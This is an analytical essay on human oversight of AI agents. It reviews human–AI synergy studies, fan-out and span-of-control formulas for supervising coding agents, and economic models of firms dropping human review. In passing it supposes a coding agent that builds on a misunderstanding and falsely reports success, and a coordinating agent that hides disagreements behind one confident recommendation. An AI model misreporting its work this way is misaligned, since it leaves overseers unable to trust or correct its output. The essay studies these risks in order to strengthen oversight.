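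A centaur still seems to need some chess knowledge to judge the suggestions. Shoresh and Loewenstein found that their trained manager had learned to pay more attention to pieces under attack, although nobody had taught it how pieces move. They concluded that a person who knew nothing about chess would probably fail as a centaur. But the expert manager gained only a little from deeper search, which suggests that extra playing strength soon stops helping.

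### Results from experiments with people

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of which used older kinds of AI than today's chatbots and agents. The experiments provided 370 comparisons on tasks ranging from medical diagnosis to spotting fake reviews. The researchers put these on one scale using Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores, measured in standard deviations.

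The average team of a person and a machine did better than the person alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the stronger of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07). The result depended heavily on which was stronger. Teams did better than either member alone when the person was stronger (g = 0.46), but worse than the machine alone when the machine was stronger (g = −0.54). They also did worse than their stronger member on decisions between fixed options (g = −0.27) and seemed to do better than that member when creating content (g = 0.19), although the second figure comes from only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance.

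One experiment in the review shows the reversal particularly well, because the same design and an equally accurate machine produced both outcomes:

| Task | Person alone | Machine alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the machine. That is plausible, but part of the explanation may be simpler. In more than 95% of the systems they reviewed, the person made the final decision. Someone who tends to trust their own judgement does little damage if they are usually right when they disagree with the machine, but a lot if they are usually wrong.

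The seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues reanalysed fit this pattern. Clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the answer of a real or simulated AI system, and then made a final decision. The teams achieved synergy only in the three studies where the clinicians were initially more accurate than the machine, in one case by only about a percentage point. In a study of knee scans, radiologists disagreed with the machine and kept their own answer 440 times, and the machine was right in 238 of those cases. The final decisions were 77% accurate, compared with 80% for the machine alone.

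Campagner and colleagues' counts show that in all four studies without synergy, clinicians wrongly kept their own answer more than five times as often as they wrongly abandoned it. This suggests that the clinicians relied on the machine too little. Committing to a diagnosis before they saw the machine's answer may have made them reluctant to change it. Campagner and colleagues instead call the failures a "dominance trap" and warn that a strong machine can lead people to rely on it too much.

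According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, groups that mixed clinicians and AI models were more accurate than either kind alone across more than 2,100 written medical cases. People and models made different errors, which partly cancelled out in the group's answer. This is encouraging for work where several people can judge the same case, but checking a coding agent this way would take a lot of labor when the agent produces a dozen changes in a morning.

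Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since updated their review for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and read the studies. The October version covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Its results resemble the earlier ones, though the two reviews share almost no studies. Teams did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). Leaving out the most unusual experiments reduced that loss to 0.20. Teams did relatively better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, but this comparison was exploratory and can't establish that dividing the work caused the improvement.

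Only 171 of the comparisons (about 9%) included the AI working alone. The rest can show that AI helped people, but not whether people helped the AI. The method also has weaknesses. In a sample of 30, a second AI agent agreed with 83% of the decisions about which papers to include, and the human checks were small. The review includes only peer-reviewed work, so it lags behind the newest models. Synergy would probably be harder to find with those models, since the earlier review found losses where the AI was already better than the person.

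### A coding benchmark that requires collaboration

In *CentaurEval*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2026) measured all three conditions for programming. They wrote 45 task templates that neither a person nor a coding agent could easily handle alone. They used ambiguous requirements, diagrams and old code with little documentation to make the tasks hard for agents. They added repetitive work, unfamiliar software libraries and a one-hour limit to make them hard for people.

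Forty-five computer science students and recent graduates each attempted two tasks alone and two with GitHub's Copilot. The researchers also ran Copilot by itself on 450 versions of the tasks. A solution counted only if it passed every test.

| Condition | Tasks solved | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 0.67% | 0.23% to 1.94% |
| Person alone | 18.89% | 12.1% to 28.2% |
| Person and agent | 31.11% | 22.5% to 41.3% |

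People solved 17 of 90 tasks alone and 28 of 90 with the agent, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain (p = 0.007). About half of the participants reported adopting a fundamentally different approach that the agent had proposed. Even when a researcher helped the agent past procedural failures, without giving any hints about the logic of the task, it solved only 2.89% of tasks.

The agent scored low largely because of how the researchers chose the tasks. They kept a template only if a baseline model solved no more than 5% of its trial versions and each of the other leading models tested solved no more than 10%. CentaurEval therefore shows that synergy is possible in coding, but doesn't measure how common it is in ordinary work. The agent was also the weaker partner, so the results match the earlier finding that teams gain when the person is stronger. They don't show whether a person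 can still improve the work of an agent that is the better programmer.

The models are old too. The main comparison used Claude Sonnet 4, and the researchers tested the models that Copilot offered in July 2025. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that whether a task needs collaboration depends on the model, and that better agents may eventually solve some of these tasks alone. Rerunning the benchmark on current agents would show how many of the 45 templates still require a person.

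### Catching the machine's errors

All of these experiments measure output, so a mistaken override counts as much as a missed error. That is reasonable in chess or bird classification, but not when one error could expose customers' records. Suppose that blocking a safe change costs $1,000 in delay and letting a dangerous one through costs $1 million. Ignoring the cost of her reading time, a reviewer is worth having if slightly more than one in every thousand changes she blocks is dangerous. She could be wrong in nearly all her disagreements with the agent, and so fail the test for synergy, yet still have a high check value, provided she sometimes notices a danger the agent has missed.

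Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) studied this ability directly in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid online raters on 3,957 questions, including whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe and whether a model was being deceptive. The most common answer among three raters was right 62.5% of the time, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. The raters were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so a perfect method for choosing between their answers would have scored 78.0%.

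As in the chess simulation, the researchers found no reliable way to capture that gain. They tried 260 set-ups that used signals such as how confident the person and the model were. Even when they picked the best rule for each set-up after seeing the results, the average score was 0.3 percentage points below that of the better single source. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports a similar difficulty in forecasting, where current models' errors did not differ from people's in the way that synergy requires, and prompts intended to make them differ had little effect.

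Help from a model made the raters less useful as a check on it. In one version, Sonnet offered three possible answers with reasons, in random order. On questions that Sonnet got wrong alone, the raters' accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with it. In another version, Google's Gemini divided the question into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about. Accuracy on questions that Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, even though the raters' overall accuracy rose slightly. On one set of questions, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts, so the raters were mostly reviewing its work, much as a developer reviews an agent's finished change.

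The harm was clearest for unsafe plans. Without help, raters missed about 10% of the detailed unsafe plans. With help, they missed about 19% in the first version and 15% in the second, though they became more accurate on safe plans. An average over all the plans would partly hide this loss, even though missed dangers matter most for a check.

Shi and colleagues caution that they did not design these comparisons to prove that the help caused the change. The raters were not specialists, and the researchers deliberately chose questions that models often got wrong, so people may have fewer chances to correct a model in everyday work. The researchers also compared a person with a second model as a partner for the first model. An oracle choosing the better of Sonnet's and Gemini's answers would have scored 74.9%, while one choosing between people's answers and either model's would have scored 78.1%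 to 79.1% on the same questions. The two models shared more errors with each other than either shared with people, which supports the worry that a second agent reviewing the first may miss some of the same problems.

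## Research on how many agents one person can supervise

Unlike the raters who judged unsafe plans, a developer running a dozen agents can't give each plan full attention. People were asking how many subordinates one supervisor can handle long before software existed. In 1922 the president of General Electric reportedly said that he had eight or nine direct reports, that this was too many, and that he was cutting the number to four or five.

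### Managers and their subordinates

In 1933 the management consultant V. A. Graicunas tried to give such rules of thumb a mathematical basis. His paper, which Gulick, Urwick and colleagues (1937) reprinted in *Papers on the Science of Administration*, counts the relationships a supervisor has to keep in mind. With n subordinates there are:

- n direct relationships, one with each person;
- n(n − 1) cross relationships, which are each person's dealings with each of the others, counted in both directions;
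- n(2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1) group relationships, which include every combination of two or more subordinates, counted once for each person in it.

These add up to n(2ⁿ⁻¹ + n − 1). Four subordinates produce 44 relationships, five produce 100, six produce 222 and twelve produce 24,708.

Graicunas concluded that a supervisor should have at most five subordinates, and most probably only four. He counted relationships but did not measure how many a manager can handle. Instead, he assumed that one supervisor can watch at most 12 cross relationships and 28 group relationships. Four subordinates produce exactly those numbers, so he had largely assumed his answer. His second count, which ignores direction and includes each group only once, gives 41 relationships for five subordinates instead of 100.

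Graicunas's exception for separate work is more useful. If subordinates' jobs rarely affect one another, most of the cross and group relationships stop mattering and the supervisor can manage more people. His example was a British general in the First World War with six direct subordinates, three of whom commanded similar brigades that had no regular dealings with one another. By the same reasoning, twelve coding agents working on twelve unrelated programs are much easier to supervise than twelve editing the same program.

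The economist Luis Garicano published a model in 2000 that explains why spans differ. Workers solve the common problems themselves and pass the rest up to a supervisor, who spends a fixed amount of time on each. A supervisor's span is then

1 ÷ (time per referred problem × share of problems referred),

with the time measured as a fraction of the time in which each worker meets one problem. Suppose each worker meets one problem an hour and the supervisor needs 12 minutes, or 0.2 hours, for each referral. If workers refer half of their problems, one supervisor can support ten workers. If they improve and refer only a tenth, one supervisor can support fifty.

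This is the best theoretical case for expecting spans to widen as coding agents improve, but it depends on workers knowing which problems they can't solve. An agent that wrongly treats a bug as fixed doesn't refer it to anyone, so the formula counts that agent as a competent worker who needs no help. The formula gives the number of workers a supervisor can help, which may be far more than the number whose mistakes she would catch.

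*The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy* calculates the best number of subordinates per supervisor by weighing supervisors' wages against the cost of slow decisions. It finds that this number should generally be higher at lower levels of an organisation.

Managers supervise more people than Graicunas would have allowed. In Gallup's surveys, the average manager's team had about 12 people in 2025, up from about 11 the year before. These averages don't show whether managers now supervise more efficiently or give each person less attention.

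### The fan-out formula

Robotics researchers faced the same problem with machines, whose working time they could measure. In 2003 Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed estimating fan-out, the number of robots one person can operate at once, from two quantities. Unattended time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably while its operator ignores it. Interaction time is how much attention it then needs before it can continue. The estimate is

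fan-out = (unattended time ÷ interaction time) + 1.

The formula gives the number of other robots the operator can attend to while one robot runs alone, and the "+ 1" adds that first robot.

Olsen and Goodrich define unattended time as how long a robot can be left alone before its performance falls below a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold lengthens the unattended time and raises the fan-out, even if neither the robot nor the operator has improved. A team could therefore report that each person supervises more agents only because it had started to tolerate worse work.

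Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, tested the idea in 2004 with simulated robots searching mazes. In each competition, eight people raced for cash prizes to find ten targets. Each had 18 robots available, more than anyone could use, and the researchers recorded how many were moving on average. They compared three kinds of robot in mazes with more or fewer obstacles:

| Robot | Average number active, 35% obstacles | Average number active, 22% obstacles |
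|---|---|---|
| Stops at any obstacle | 1.46 | 1.84 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.94 | 3.36 |
| Plans a path around nearby obstacles | 5.11 | 9.09 |

In the easier maze, the same people with the same controls could keep about five times as many of the smartest robots active as the simplest ones. When the researchers shrank the picture so that players had to scroll, the number of path-planning robots they could keep active in the harder maze fell from 5.11 to 3.97. Motivation also mattered. In earlier trials, some volunteers who were paid the same regardless of results kept few robots active, although videotapes showed that they could have managed more.

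These figures would probably be lower for real robots. The simulated robots never crashed or damaged anything, so people had less reason to watch them. The researchers also counted a robot as active whenever it was moving, even if it wasn't searching anywhere useful.

### Applying the formula to coding agents

Suppose a coding agent works for 30 minutes and then needs 10 minutes of a developer's attention. The formula gives 30 ÷ 10 + 1 = 4 agents. If a better model can work alone for 90 minutes and still needs only 10 minutes of attention, the number rises to 10.

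But an agent that works three times as long will usually write about three times as much code. If reviewing that code takes 30 minutes instead of 10, the developer can still supervise only 90 ÷ 30 + 1 = 4 agents. Longer runs let her supervise more agents only if she spends less time reviewing each line of code.

Faster agents can even reduce the number one person can supervise. If an agent writes twice as much code in the same 90 minutes, and the review therefore takes an hour, the formula gives 2.5 agents. Olsen and Wood saw a similar effect when they made the bouncing robots five times faster. The robots reached obstacles sooner and needed help more often, so the average number active fell from 4.44 to 1.62. But multiplying the number of active robots by their speed shows that together they covered about 80% more ground in the same time. A developer with fewer, faster agents may likewise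 produce more software.

The original formula also assumes that no robot ever waits. Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, point out that this requires an operator who is never idle while a vehicle needs help, always chooses the right vehicle and never faces two requests at once. They describe a correction that Cummings and colleagues had proposed:

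fan-out = unattended time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

The waiting time includes the time before the operator notices that a vehicle needs help and the time the vehicle spends in a queue while the operator deals with another one. In the coding example, 15 minutes of waiting reduces the number of agents one person can supervise from 4 to 90 ÷ (30 + 15) + 1 = 3.

In practice, the waiting time grows with the number of agents. RAND's *Application of queuing theory to the "span of control"* treats a supervisor as the server in a queue, like a cashier with a line of customers. The same approach works for the first example, in which agents run for 30 minutes and need 10 minutes of attention. If both times vary randomly around those averages, a standard queueing formula gives these results:

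| Agents | Average wait for attention | Runs reviewed per hour | Share of supervisor's time in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1.5 | 25% |
| 2 | 2.5 minutes | 2.8 | 47% |
| 4 | 10 minutes | 4.8 | 79% |
| 6 | 23 minutes | 5.7 | 95% |
| 12 | 80 minutes | 6.0 | almost 100% |

The developer spends ten minutes reviewing each run, so she can review at most six an hour, however many agents she starts. Going from six agents to twelve raises her output by only about a third of a run per hour, and finished work then waits well over an hour for her review. To handle twelve agents without a queue, she would have to spend less than three minutes on each run, even if their requests arrived perfectly evenly.

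### Experiments with drone operators

Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, reviewed experiments in which one person controlled several unmanned vehicles, mostly drones. In one experiment, people directed simulated combat aircraft. The researchers combined the results with a computer model to find how many aircraft per operator would minimize a combined measure of fuel use, missed targets and operator-caused delays. The best number was between two and four, and the model predicted that performance would become significantly worse beyond about five.

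Across the review, the maximum number one person could control effectively ranged from one to twelve. One person could manage only one small drone when navigating it and operating its camera without help, and an autopilot raised that to two. When the computer proposed actions for the person to approve, the maximum was about four or five. It reached eight to twelve only when automation did nearly all the navigating, or acted unless the person vetoed it in time. Cummings and colleagues assigned the levels of automation after the fact, and the missions differed greatly, so these numbers can't establish a precise limit for each level. But they suggest that the highest numbers depended on people making fewer of the decisions.

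In one set of experiments with up to four drones, operators performed better and understood the situation better when the computer needed their approval to act than when it acted unless they objected. But requiring approval did not guarantee attention. In another experiment, operators became used to "automatically accepting the usually correct proposals" of simulated combat drones, and the drones attacked more non-targets.

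The same problem occurred in combat during the Iraq war, when American Patriot missile crews could veto the system's decision to fire but had only about 15 seconds to do so. The system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. Confusing and often wrong displays and the crews' lack of training also contributed.

The highest number comes from a military field exercise at Fort Campbell in November 2021. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can. Two trained commanders took turns directing a swarm of ground robots and drones through a virtual-reality headset. They completed their missions, and estimates of their workload, based mostly on physical measurements, showed overload in only 3.2% of 12,181 cases.

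The commanders usually gave orders to groups, such as to survey a building, and software chose suitable robots and planned their routes. Much of the mission came from a plan the team had prepared and tested in simulation. A commander might therefore have had only a handful of groups to follow at a time, rather than a hundred separate robots. Software teams could organise agents in the same way, with one instruction covering many small changes. But Adams and colleagues measured workload and mission success, and a commander with a comfortable workload can still miss one robot that is doing something wrong.

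### What the formulas leave out

When an operator returns to a robot, she has to work out where it is, what it was trying to do and what has gone wrong. Olsen and Goodrich thought this switching effort was probably the largest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots became. Olsen and Wood's experiment with robot speeds supports this view. Each interaction seemed to need about 39% more attention when people had 4.44 bouncing robots active than when they had 1.62, although the controls were the same. The basic formula treats interaction time as fixed, so it will overestimate how many machines a person can add. For a developer, switching probably takes more effort when the agents are working on different programs, since she has to recall a different design each time.

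People also misjudge how long a machine can safely work alone. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) separated the time a robot can work by itself from the time its operator thinks it can. They found that the two most common fan-out models overestimated how many robots people handled, and that the overestimate grew as the operator's estimate moved further from the robot's real ability. A developer will interrupt work that was going well if they trust an agent too little, and may leave it running long after it has gone wrong if they trust it too much.

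This matters most when an agent does not report its faults. The formula with waiting time measures an unnoticed fault only by the minutes before someone notices it, which is reasonable for a drone circling while it waits for instructions. But a coding agent that has misunderstood its task may build more code on the mistake and report success. If the mistake exposes customers' data, the damage may have little to do with how long it went unnoticed. Such an agent also seems to need less attention than one that stops to ask questions, so the formula would wrongly give a higher number of agents per developer.

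The formulas also treat each machine as independent. Two coding agents can each make a correct change that fails when combined with the other's, and the developer won't discover this by reviewing the changes separately. Graicunas's basic point holds, because each new agent on a shared program can affect the work of all the others. His count exaggerates the problem, though, since most combinations of twelve agents will never matter.

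One common way to help a person supervise more agents is to put another agent in charge of them. The coordinating agent divides up the work, manages the other agents and tells the person only about problems that need a decision. Support to Develop's *AI Does Not Eliminate Span of Control. It Creates a New One*, a 2026 opinion piece, argues that this moves the limit without removing it, because the coordinating agent now decides what the person sees. That agent may also merge the other agents' disagreements into one confident recommendation.

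Olsen and Goodrich described an early version of this problem, warning that a bad measure of which machine needs attention can be worse than checking each machine in turn. In their example, a security system saves a guard from checking every screen by showing whichever camera has detected the most movement, but in a windstorm it will keep showing waving trees. A coordinating agent that ranks changes by how many tests fail would have a similar weakness, because the most dangerous change might pass every test.

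### Whether a wider span means thinner oversight

Good counts of how many coding agents developers run at once are scarce. Duthu, one engineer, reports going from two agents to occasional peaks of a dozen. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, observed 19 experienced developers and listed the tools they used. Only one used two separate agents independently, and two others ran theirs inside software for coordinating agents. But the researchers listed products, and a developer can run many copies of the same one. Each participant also brought a single task to a session of about 40 minutes, which gave them little reason to run many agents. Park and colleagues did find that waiting for an agent had become a distinct stage of the work, and that some developers handed part of the supervision to other agents.

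Even a reliable count of agents per person would not measure how well people were supervising them. A developer might go from four agents to twelve because better tests and clearer summaries let her find the same faults in a third of the time, or because she had stopped reading most of the code. The number of agents and approved changes would be the same in either case.

Counting the faults she catches could be misleading too. Suppose she starts with four agents, which make 10 dangerous changes, and she catches 5. She then moves to twelve agents, which make 30, and she catches only 6. Her manager might conclude that her oversight had improved because she caught more, but the number she missed rose from 5 to 24.

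A firm could test a supervisor's oversight by planting known faults in some of the agents' changes and removing the faults before release. It could then measure the share she caught and how long she took. If she caught the same share while supervising more agents, her oversight would have become more efficient, but a falling share would mean it had become less thorough. The planted faults would need to resemble the ones agents really make, including faults that pass the tests, and she should not know which changes contain them.

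Less thorough oversight may still be acceptable if the agents have improved. If they made dangerous changes only a tenth as often, the developer with twelve agents would miss about half as many as she did with four, despite catching a smaller share. The firm would also need to know how often its agents make dangerous changes. It can't learn that from planted faults, so it would have to examine a random sample of ordinary changes much more thoroughly than usual.

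Without such measurements, a large increase in the number of agents one person supervises is better evidence that oversight has become thinner than that it has become more efficient. A developer who triples her number of agents without changing how she reviews their work has about a third as much time for each. Some of the increase could be a real gain, since better displays and more capable machines clearly helped operators in the robot experiments. But in the drone studies, people supervised the most drones when they had handed over most of the decisions, and the studies did not show that operators still caught the same share of errors.

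## Economic models of when firms stop paying for human review

As coding agents improve, they leave fewer faults for a developer to catch, so her review may no longer be worth its cost to the firm even if she catches the same share of faults as before. A short formula gives the point at which this happens, and shows that the firm reaches it well before the people its software can harm would want it to stop paying for review.

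### The value of reviewing one change

For a firm, the average value of having a person review one change is

value = (p × d × L) − ((1 − p) × w × G) − c.

- p is the error rate, the share of changes that contain a harmful error.
- d is the detection rate, the share of those errors that the reviewer finds and stops.
- L is the average loss when an error gets through.
- w is the share of good changes that she wrongly blocks or spoils, and G is what each of those mistakes costs.
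- c is the cost of the review, meaning her time and the delay to the release.

Improvements to changes that already worked would add to the total. The example below assumes that the agents' code leaves no room for any.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a review costs $50 and the reviewer catches half of the errors. Each error she misses costs the firm $2,000, and she wrongly interferes with 2% of good changes, at a cost of $100 each. If 20% of changes contain errors, she prevents an average of $200 in losses per change and spoils $1.60 of good work, so the firm gains about $148 after paying for the review. If only 1% contain errors, she prevents an average of $10 in losses, and the firm loses about $42 per review.

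Suppose an uncaught error does $20,000 of damage, of which the firm bears $2,000. The other $18,000 falls on people outside the firm and is called the external loss.

| Error rate | Value of a review to the firm | Value to society as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +$148 | +$1,948 |
| 5.2% | about $0 | +$468 |
| 1% | −$42 | +$48 |
| 0.52% | −$47 | about $0 |

When the error rate is between 5.2% and 0.52%, the firm profits from dropping a review that society should want it to keep. If the error rate halved every year, agents would pass through that range in a little over three years, and after that nobody would have a reason to pay for review. But the loss from each error may rise above $20,000, because a firm that trusts its agents more will give them larger changes to more important systems. That would keep review worthwhile for longer.

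The result depends heavily on the cost of a review. If a review cost $5 instead of $50, the firm would keep reviewing until the error rate fell to about 0.7%, and at $200 it would stop at about 20%. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which concerns AI in regulated firms, argues that when people check every output, the cost of checking it relative to producing it determines whether a tool pays. Checking details copied from a form is much faster than copying them, but checking a judgement can take nearly as long as making it. Code includes both cases, since a developer can spot a misplaced button by looking at the screen, while a change to the rules about who can read which records may take as long to verify as to write.

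A firm may cut its checking abruptly. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models workers who decide whether to hand a task to an AI system and how deeply to check the result, and finds that small differences can produce abrupt shifts in behaviour. In the simplest case, each extra error costs the same amount to find, so it is worth looking for all of them while the error rate is above the break-even point and for none once it falls below. In practice, hard errors cost more to find, as the paper notes, so many firms would probably keep a quick look after giving up careful reading.

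### Effort and skill

The formula treats the detection rate as fixed, although it depends on how hard the reviewer tries. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) gives the share of final outputs that are correct as

1 − p × (1 − q),

where q is a detection rate that rises with effort. If she catches half of the errors, her checking lifts that share from 80% to 90% when the agent gets a fifth of its changes wrong, but only from 99% to 99.5% when it gets one in a hundred wrong. The paper proves that if a firm's payments depend only on how accurate the results are, the cost of keeping people attentive grows without limit as the AI improves.

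Suppose a reviewer would read a change carefully for $20. At the higher error rate, careful reading raises the chance of a correct result by ten percentage points, so a bonus of $200 for each correct change would persuade her to do it. At the lower rate, it raises the chance by only half a point, so the bonus would have to be $4,000, twice what an error costs the firm. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains a version of this problem, which Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call the "human-AI contracting paradox". A firm could avoid it by rewarding the reviewer for catching planted faults, because the firm decides how often those appear.

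Skill can decline along with effort. *The Institutional Window* (2026) sets out a "reliability paradox", in which people learn by dealing with the machine's failures and lose skill on cases they leave to the machine. The share of cases they must work on themselves to stay equally skilled is

γ ÷ (φ × p + γ),

where p is again the error rate, φ is how fast they learn from failures and γ is how fast unused skill fades. If φ is ten times γ, people need to work on a third of the cases when the machine fails a fifth of the time, and on 91% of them when it fails once in a hundred. A firm that had brought in agents to save labour could hardly agree to that.

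The paradox depends heavily on the assumption that people learn nothing from checking correct work. *The Institutional Window* shows that it holds in principle unless checking a correct output teaches as much as diagnosing a failure. But if it teaches half as much, extending the same formula gives a required share of 14% at the high error rate and 17% at the low one, so the share still rises as the machine improves, but by too little to matter.

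### Who bears the loss

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model a firm that chooses how much to spend on checking. It tries to minimise

spending on checking + ℓ × (1 − τ) × (1 − s) × N,

where N is the amount of work its agents do, s is the share of that work it can verify, τ measures how well the agents' aims match people's, and ℓ is the part of the harm that the firm actually pays for, through lawsuits, insurance, penalties or lost reputation. Spending on checking rises with ℓ and N and falls as τ improves. When ℓ is close to zero, spending falls to the lowest feasible level, however much harm the agents do to others. The firm in the earlier example pays for a tenth of the damage, and would keep reviewing for as long as society wanted if a law made it pay for the rest.

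The prediction that firms check more as their agents do more work applies to checks with a fixed cost, such as automated tests. A firm might spend $10,000 a month on tests that catch half of the errors. At a 1% error rate, the tests save $10 per change, so they save more than they cost once the agents make more than 1,000 changes a month. Human review has no such economy of scale because, as in the earlier formula, doubling the number of changes doubles both its benefits and its costs. A growing firm can therefore spend more on checking every year while paying for less human review, especially since the tests leave fewer errors for a person to find.

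### Rare disasters and shared faults

An average loss of $2,000 per error can leave out a small chance of a much larger loss. Suppose that one error in a thousand costs the firm $10 million and the rest still cost $2,000 each. The average loss rises to about $12,000, and the break-even error rate falls from 5.2% to 0.9%. At an error rate of 1%, the firm would gain $8 from a review instead of losing $42.

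The firm would have trouble learning this from experience. At that error rate, the $10 million error occurs once in 100,000 changes. Ten engineers working at the pace of Lopopolo's team at OpenAI would take more than 11 years to make that many changes. A manager who looked back over two years without that error would estimate the average loss at $2,000 and conclude that review was a waste of money.

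A firm has less reason to review if it can't pay for the full damage or if its reviewer misses the most expensive errors. A firm with only $1 million to lose would go bankrupt after a $10 million error, and its creditors and customers would bear the other $9 million. Its break-even rate is then about 3.5%, even though it is legally liable for the whole loss. The reviewer may also be worse at spotting disastrous errors than ordinary ones. If she catches only a tenth of the $10 million errors, the break-even rate for a firm that can pay in full is 2.6%. The value of review therefore depends on how often she catches the expensive errors, and her average detection rate is a poor measure of that.

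Faults shared by many agents also change the calculation. Suppose a firm makes 1,000 changes, each costing it $2,000 if it contains an uncaught error. If errors are independent and occur in 1% of changes, the firm expects ten errors and a loss of $20,000. If instead there is a 1% chance that the agents make the same mistake in every change, the expected loss is the same, but the firm loses $2 million at once if the mistake occurs.

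Reading ten of the changes costs $500 and prevents about $100 of losses if errors are independent. If the changes share a fault, ten separate chances to notice it would make discovery almost certain and save nearly $20,000. That estimate is optimistic, because a reviewer who misses the fault the first time may well miss it every time. But even if she has only a 50% chance of recognising it at all, reading a few changes saves about $10,000. Reading the other 990 would add almost nothing, which is a good argument for reviewing only a sample when faults are shared.

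If several firms use the same coding agent, a reviewer at one firm who discovers a flaw in it could protect all of them. The firm that pays the reviewer gets only its own share of that benefit, so it has too little reason to look for flaws. Catalini and colleagues warn that if two agents miss the same flaws, asking the second to look instead may only give the firm false confidence.

### Two competing firms

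At a 1% error rate, the firm in the example would drop review even if it had no rivals. Competition can make the firm stop reviewing earlier and can leave both competitors worse off.

Suppose two similar firms each decide whether to review their agents' changes. Dropping review saves a firm $52 a change ($50 for the review itself and $2 of good work that review spoils) but adds $10 of losses from the firm's own errors. If only one firm drops review, it keeps the whole saving and takes $20 of profit from its slower rival. If both do, neither wins customers from the other, and price competition passes the $52 on to customers, leaving each firm with $10 of extra losses. The table shows the result for Firm A, then Firm B, in dollars per change, compared with both keeping review.

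| | Firm B keeps review | Firm B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A keeps review | 0, 0 | −20, +62 |
| Firm A drops review | +62, −20 | −10, −10 |

Each firm does better by dropping review, whatever the other does. Both therefore drop it and lose $10 each, when keeping it would have left them both at zero. If customers bear all the external loss, their prices fall by $52 but their expected harm rises by $90.

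A firm without rivals stops reviewing when the error rate falls below 5.2%, but one that can take $20 of profit from a slower rival has an incentive to stop at about 7.2%. In this example, the external loss causes most of the gap between the firm's interests and society's, and competition causes only a little. Competition would matter more in a market where being a week late loses the customer for good.

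Changing the assumptions can remove the dilemma. If customers could tell which firm reviewed its code, they should be willing to pay up to $90 more for protection that costs $52 to provide, and the firm that kept review would win business. If each firm had to pay for all the damage it caused, a firm that was alone in dropping review would save $52 and capture $20 but pay $100 for damage. Firms would also keep review if it were both cheap and quick. If a review cost $5 and the faster firm could capture only $2, a firm that dropped review would lose $1 overall.

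Repeated competition may also keep firms reviewing. Suppose each firm reviews until it sees the other stop, then stops for good. The first to stop gains $62 in the first month and loses $10 in every month after that, so stopping doesn't pay if each firm values next month's profit at least 86% as much as this month's. If a firm can hide the change for six months, the threshold rises to about 98%. An established company is probably patient enough in either case, but a start-up with a year's money left may not be. The arrangement also gets harder to maintain as the number of rivals grows, because each firm has more competitors to watch.

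Firms that bear their own losses may still stop paying for human review if those losses arrive late. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had people and language models play a game in which two companies race for at least five rounds, and nine on average. A safe choice moves a company forward by 1 and an unsafe one by 1.5. The unsafe choice has a higher payoff in every round, whatever the rival does, but at the end the company risks losing everything, with a probability that depends on how often it chose the unsafe option. A manager whose bonus depends on this quarter's output faces much the same choice, even in a firm that will eventually bear the full loss.

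### The race to the precipice

The best-known model of competitors skimping on safety, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), is about building a powerful AI system, not using one. Each of n teams has a random skill level between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety builds the system first. It succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, so at e = 1 another team's success is as bad as a disaster.

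When no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, the result takes only a few steps to derive. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e. Against this, the team has a 1 in n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made its own system more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance when

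s = μ ÷ (e × n),

and if that comes to 1 or more, nobody cuts safety at all. With two bitter rivals (e = 1) and μ = 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such rivals it is 80%. Two rivals with half the enmity take every precaution.

In this model, disaster becomes more likely when teams know more about skill levels. If the two bitter rivals know how skilled they are, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. When skill matters more (μ = 4), the chance is zero if teams know nothing about skill, 8% if they know only their own and 23% if they also know each other's. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a stronger reason to take risks.

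In the model, teams cut safety even though a disaster would destroy the value of the race for everyone, including the winner. This makes it a stronger warning than the external-loss argument, but the model assumes a single race with one prize, in which each team chooses its level of safety once. Most software firms can come second and stay in business, and they can resume review next month if a rival does. The model also omits customers and courts.

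Fudenberg and Koh (2026) give the strongest reply in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* by modeling rivals that respond to one another. Two firms continually choose how fast to advance, from zero to full speed, while safety improves at a fixed fraction g of full speed. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk increases with the gap between the leading firm and safety. Each firm gains from its own progress and loses a somewhat smaller amount from its rival's.

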